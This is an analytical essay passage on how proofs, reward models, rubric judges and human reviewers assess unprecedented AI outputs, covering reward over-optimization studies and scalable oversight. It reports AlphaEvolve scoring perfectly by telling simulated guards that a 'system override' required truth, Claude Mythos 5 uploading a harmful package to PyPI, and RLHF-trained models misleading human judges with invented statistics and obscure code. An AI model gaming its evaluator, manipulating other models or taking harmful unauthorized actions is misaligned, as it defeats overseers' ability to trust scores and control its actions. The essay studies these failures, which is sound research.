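Even a score without errors may measure the wrong thing. In a problem about covering a square grid with tiles, the team asked AlphaEvolve for a method that worked for grids of every size but scored it only on sizes that were perfect squares. AlphaEvolve found the best arrangement for all of those, but its results for other sizes were inconsistent. The delivery company could have the same problem even with a much more rigorous criterion, such as a Lean proof that a van round delivers every parcel by six o'clock to its address or to a consenting neighbor. The proof would not cover how many parcels end up in one neighbor's hallway. The company could also prove that no hallway gets more than five parcels, but only if someone thought to add that limit.

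A score also doesn't show how a system earned it. In one of the team's experiments, AlphaEvolve had to write a program that found a $110 prize by questioning three guards, some of whom might lie. Inexpensive language models played the guards. Within minutes AlphaEvolve found a logically perfect strategy, but the program won only $83 on average because the guards misunderstood complicated questions. AlphaEvolve first tried clearer wording. It then proposed attacking "the framework of the simulation itself", and its final program told the guards that a system override required them to tell the truth. That program won $110 every time, so anyone who saw only the final score would have thought AlphaEvolve had solved the puzzle.

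A correct proof can still leave people without an explanation. Anthropic says a formal proof should not replace one that people can understand, although formal proofs may be the only feasible way to keep up with AI-generated mathematics. A Computational Complexity post observes that researchers working on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluids had started using Lean to claim theorems with a time-stamp before writing a proper explanation. The post appeared the day after OpenAI announced a solution to the famous Navier–Stokes problem. Hours before that announcement, Tristan Buckmaster had described his group's progress and his dealings with the company. Some commenters on the Computational Complexity post questioned how OpenAI uses other researchers' work. Checking the proof in Lean can't answer that question, because the code doesn't record whose ideas led to it.

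Exact checks can sometimes apply to conduct as well. A firewall that blocked all outside connections would have kept Claude Mythos 5 from uploading its harmful package to PyPI, however original or persuasive its reasons were. This works because a program can test whether a connection is to the outside, but nobody has written a rule for treating a customer fairly that a program can test.

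## Learned and human judges of unprecedented results

A person or a reward model has to judge whether a delivery plan treats customers fairly. Much of the optimists' case depends on how well such judges assess plans unlike any they have seen.

### Whether judging is easier than doing

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, argues that alignment generalizes further than capabilities, the opposite of Soares's claim. He reasons that judging an outcome is easier than bringing it about, so a system's grasp of what people want should extend further than its abilities. Byrnes illustrates the idea in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* by saying that he doesn't know how to make a super-plague but is certainly against making one.

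Millidge's argument is partly empirical. Developers can often make a useful reward model easily by adding a small layer to a language model. In his view, language models also judge ethical questions about as well as people do. Children know what they want long before they can get it, and most adults find it easier to criticize a result than to produce a better one.

His other arguments are theoretical. Checking a proof is generally easier than finding one, and he expects something similar to hold for values. A judge who is unsure can also be cautious and assume that an option is bad, whereas a system trying to achieve something has to explore.

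The small layer is weak evidence because it sits on a large network that has already learned from a large amount of text. The comparison with proofs works only if the judge has a reliable test, and it leaves out the difference between judging an outcome and judging a plan. Most people would object to forty strangers coming to one customer's door every evening, but a dispatcher who sees only a list of van movements has to work out that this will happen, which takes some of the same skill as planning. Playing safe works only if the judge can detect its own uncertainty, and a judge that always played safe would have rejected AlphaGo's move 37.

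Byrnes adds that human preferences are sometimes a poor guide. Governments fund research on dangerous viruses although, in his view, the risk of a leak far outweighs the benefits, and a judge that copied those preferences would approve of the research. But his account of mathematics supports Millidge's view. People built most of mathematics without proof checkers, relying on what Byrnes calls discernment, a sense of whether ideas are plausible and fit together. Discernment can improve with practice even without outside confirmation, so judgment can sometimes extend well beyond the cases that trained it.

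Millidge makes an exception for a policy trained directly against a reward model without constraints, when one network is much more powerful than the other. Such a policy might find the reward model's weak points. He notes that current systems typically have this difference in power, so the exception could cover a good deal of ordinary training.

### A familiar question about an unfamiliar answer

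A judge's input includes the output it evaluates, so a novel output from a planner is a novel input for the judge. If a planner answers a routine request with the first van swap anyone has seen, the judge's input is new even though the request was ordinary and the judge is asked a very familiar question, "Is this good?"

A search for high scores also favors answers that the judge overrates, so these new inputs aren't a random sample. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible outputs, two common (49% probability each) and one rare (2%). The reward combines true acceptability with an irrelevant feature that the rare output has. In ordinary samples, higher rewards go with better outputs, so the reward model looks sound. But the rare output has the highest reward. If it scores 0.2 points more than either of the others and the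 KL penalty's β is 0.04, the ideal trained policy produces it at least 75% of the time.

### Reward-model over-optimization

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human ratings would have been too expensive, so they used the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the gold standard instead. This model compared 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller proxy reward models on 90,000 of the comparisons. They then optimized a language model against each proxy, by best-of-n sampling or by reinforcement learning, and scored the results with the gold-standard model.

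At first both scores rose. Later the proxy score kept rising while the gold score fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold scores followed

best-of-n: d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: d × (α − β × ln d)

Here α reflects how quickly optimization raises the gold score at first, and β how strongly further optimization lowers it. (This β is unrelated to the one in the KL penalty.) Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.2. With best-of-n sampling, the gold score peaks at 1.25 when the divergence is 6.25 nats, which takes about 1,400 samples per answer. It would return to zero at 25 nats, but reaching that point would take an impractical 200 billion samples per answer. Reinforcement learning has no such practical limit, and it used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement.

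Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data from up to 1,000 samples, and it correctly predicted the results for 60,000. Larger proxies and more comparisons raised the peak gold score. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were hardly better than chance. A KL penalty made the gold score level off sooner but didn't improve it at a given divergence, so the penalty worked much like stopping early. The researchers warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

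One finding counts against the worry that more capable policies are better at exploiting a judge. Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their peak gold scores at almost the same divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was about the same. But both models were small by today's standards, and neither could reason at length about what its judge would score highly.

Independent, normally distributed errors would have made the gains smaller than the proxies predicted, but would not have caused a decline. The proxies' errors must therefore have had heavier tails or been connected with what optimization favored. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes a harmless kind of error, in which a proxy overrates every answer by the same amount. The proxy still ranks the answers correctly, so selecting for high scores does no damage.

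### Newer reward models

Many developers now have a language model grade each answer against a rubric, a written list of criteria. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model this way on medical questions, with GPT-4o mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, they also had a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, grade answers to a separate set of questions. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and had fallen to about 28% by step 600, while the training judge's score rose to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell 21.5 points from its peak. Randomly leaving out about half the criteria at each step, so that no single trick always raised the score, reduced that fall to 16.4 points.

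The stronger judge could also be wrong, but a constant bias would not make its score fall while the other judge's rose. The problem also occurs in other kinds of training. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to favor apologies. The policy kept apologizing until training collapsed. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a legal reasoning model's accuracy on 84 test questions fell from 50% to 33% between steps 15 and 45 of training, while its proxy reward rose. The KL divergence at step 45 was only about 0.007. By the end of training, its answers were correct less often but looked more like a lawyer's work, because they were longer and contained more citations and legal jargon.

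A judge that does well on a fixed test can still be a poor guide for training. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) compared judges that reason before choosing the better of two pieces of creative writing with judges that choose at once. The reasoning judges agreed more often with a gold standard on existing texts, but training on feedback from the judges that chose at once produced better policies in seven of eight matched comparisons. The gold standard was a trained model, and a small follow-up with a different gold standard was inconclusive. Larger judges helped substantially, even when they were already larger than the policy, which is some evidence against Millidge's claim that reward modeling is the easy part.

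Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much optimization a given amount of feedback can support. In their simplified model, the true quality of each possible answer is an independent draw from a normal distribution, and comparisons reveal nothing about answers that don't appear in them. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, so the best a policy can do is pick the best of those that suit the request. This gives

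gain in true quality ≤ σ × √(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

where σ is the standard deviation of quality, K is the KL budget in nats, and p is the chance that an answer suits a given request. Even if p is 1, 300,000 comparisons can't make use of more than about 13 nats. That is slightly less than it takes to always choose a one-in-a-million output. Starting from 600 comparisons, collecting 500 times as many raises the limit by less than 40%.

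The predicted pattern fitted the results well when smaller reward models learned from comparisons supplied by a 70-billion-parameter one, though the researchers selected or reweighted existing samples rather than training a policy. Their formula assumes that a reward model has no information about an answer it has never compared, which is a harsh assumption for unprecedented answers. Real reward models can generalize from similar cases, so the formula doesn't show that they must fail on a new plan, but it suggests that collecting more comparisons alone is a slow way to make them reliable.

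### Predictors that choose their own test cases

Protein engineers face the same difficulty. They train a model on lab-measured proteins, then search for a new sequence, such as a more active enzyme, that the model rates above all of them. Fannjiang and Listgarten (2023), in *Is novelty predictable?*, point out that finding anything new requires searching outside the training data, where a learned model is least trustworthy.

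They call the resulting change feedback covariate shift. In ordinary covariate shift, the new inputs come from a different distribution but don't depend on the particular training examples. In design, the new inputs do depend on those examples, because the examples shape the predictor that guides the search. If a faulty measurement makes a mediocre enzyme look excellent, the search will move toward closely related enzymes, for which the predictions are wrong for the same reason.

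One correction gives more weight to training examples that resemble the new designs. Suppose that, of 1,000 measured proteins, 10 get a weight of 90 each and the rest get 0.1. The model then learns from the equivalent of about 12 proteins, by the usual formula (the square of the total weight divided by the sum of the squared weights). Engineers also can't calculate the weights until they know which designs the search will reach, and that depends on the model. They can deal with this by retraining the model after each step of the search.

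Importance weights are easy to calculate for language models, which assign a probability to every text, but they are of little use once the policy has moved far from the one that generated the training examples. If it has moved 100 nats, a typical new answer is around e^100 times more probable than it was under the old policy, and hardly any training example would resemble it enough to be informative.

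Fannjiang and Listgarten also recommend building in knowledge that doesn't come from the examples. A model based on physics may be less accurate than a learned one near the training data but should be more reliable far from it. A delivery company could build in the number of parcels a hallway can hold, but it has nothing like a law of physics for fairness.

Other methods estimate how far to trust each prediction. A Bayesian model starts with a range of possible explanations, gives more weight to those that fit the data, and usually becomes less certain further from its examples. But that uncertainty depends on the model's starting assumptions and comes with no guarantee. Conformal prediction tests each possible value for a new protein and keeps those that would be consistent with the training data. Fannjiang and others have adapted it to feedback covariate shift, so that a 90% range contains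 the true value 90% of the time. That guarantee holds on average over repeated draws of training data and designs, not for any particular protein. The method also requires an estimate of how the distribution of designed proteins differs from that of the training data. For an unprecedented plan, a range that reflects the real uncertainty might run from excellent to terrible, but the company would at least know to ask someone.

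### People as judges

Asking a person to judge a result helps only if they can tell good work from work that merely looks good. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs, using rewards intended to approximate human approval. People had three minutes to judge each answer or ten to judge each program. After this training, they approved the models' work 6 to 14 percentage points more often, although it was hardly more accurate. The share of wrong story answers they accepted rose from 41% to 65% with one reward model and from 47% to 70% with another. The share of wrong programs they accepted rose from 30% to 48%. The trained models invented convincing statistics and wrote tangled code that passed the few tests people tried.

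Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems in this experiment. The reward models for the story questions never saw the stories. The model answering the questions saw only a short opening passage, which in 86–88% of cases did not contain enough information to answer the question, so it could learn to give plausible answers but rarely correct ones. Chandna and colleagues repaired one version of the experiment, using a newer model that could read the full stories. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the reward hacking disappeared. They did not repeat the human study. The original paper's first author told them that the reward model's limited access to the story was deliberate, because judges in earlier research hadn't seen the whole story either. Chandna and colleagues reply that those judges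 had other sources of information.

The original percentages are therefore a poor estimate of what ordinary training does. They may be more relevant to unprecedented work, where the judge often can't check the answer. Training against a judge that couldn't check answers produced ones that fooled people who could read the story but didn't have enough time to study it.

More recent results give little reason to think an AI assistant solves the problem. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies in which people judged answers in fields where they were unlikely to know anything the model didn't. Neither consulting the model nor other simple forms of help gave them an overall advantage. *READY or Not* (2026) cites an analysis of 106 studies in which people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. According to research cited in *Measuring the Gap Between Human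 and LLM Research Ideas* (2026), models' own reviews of papers focus too much on technical validity and too little on novelty, compared with experts' reviews.

### Research ideas before and after a trial

Experts with plenty of time can also misjudge something new. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) had 43 researchers carry out research ideas about language models that reviewers had already scored. People had written 19 of the ideas, and a system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written the other 24. The researchers received their ideas at random within topics they had chosen and spent an average of 103 hours on each. Other experts then reviewed the finished projects without knowing where the ideas came from.

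| Score out of 10 | AI ideas before | AI ideas after | Human ideas before | Human ideas after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.8 | 4.7 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| Excitement | 5.7 | 3.9 | 4.4 | 4.5 |
| Effectiveness | 6.0 | 4.1 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| Overall | 5.4 | 3.4 | 4.6 | 4.0 |

The AI ideas lost their lead on every measure. They finished slightly behind, but with only 43 projects that difference could be due to chance. The larger drop for AI ideas is better established. Reviewers of the proposals had often assumed that a method would work, whereas reviewers of the finished projects could see the results and noticed missing comparisons or heavy computing requirements. In six projects, all with AI ideas, the researchers replaced a planned evaluation by people with an automatic one. Leaving them out didn't change the conclusion.

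Even the novelty scores of the AI ideas fell by about a point, although nobody had changed the central methods. The first reviewers may have mistaken an attractive description for originality. The ideas all concerned ways of prompting language models, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet is now an old model, so the size of the drop may not apply to current systems. A more lasting finding is that scores from before and after the projects were carried out were mostly only weakly related, so the experts could predict little about how a project would turn out from their first impressions.

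### Critique, decomposition and trials

Scalable oversight refers to methods of supervising systems that are better at a task than their supervisors. In critique, a second model looks for faults and a person checks them, which helps because confirming a particular fault is often easier than finding it. A dispatcher might not notice that a plan sends forty people to one address, but could confirm it in a minute once a critic pointed it out. But the critic may miss a new kind of harm for the same reason the planner did, and training it on people's approval could teach it to raise persuasive but false objections. In debate, two models argue opposite sides. According to *Confirmation bias*, debate has beaten advice from a single model when that model argued for the wrong answer half the time, but there is no known published test in which any such method helped human judges do better than freely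 consulting a modern frontier model.

Decomposition divides the judgment among people or models who can each handle a part. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) shows how to combine weak signals from experts when no single expert can find the right answer but each may be able to rule out a wrong one. Suppose a question has four options and an expert rules out one of the three wrong ones at random. If the model's answer is wrong, the expert has a one-in-three chance of rejecting it. So if experts reject 10% of the model's answers, about 30% of all its answers are wrong. This works when people can list the possible answers in advance, which they can't do for an unprecedented plan. A harm that comes from combining several parts may also fall outside every expert's field.

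Companies may not yet use these methods much. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds no documented case of a leading AI developer using a scalable oversight protocol of this kind in production.

Real-world trials show what a plan does, instead of predicting it. The delivery company could try van swaps on three rounds for a week and ask the customers about them, including the one whose hallway filled up. It could then retrain its reward model on their answers, much as a protein engineer adds new measurements. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that retraining on fresh human feedback slows over-optimization, though each round helps less than the one before.

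Trials are expensive, so someone still has to choose which plans to test. Si and colleagues suggest training a model on past results to predict which research ideas will work, and possibly using its predictions as a reward. That would save a lot of labor but create another learned judge for a policy to exploit. Trials can also miss damage that takes years to appear, and some plans do harm the first time anyone tries them. For example, a trial of Claude Mythos 5's plan to upload its package to PyPI would have meant carrying out the attack.
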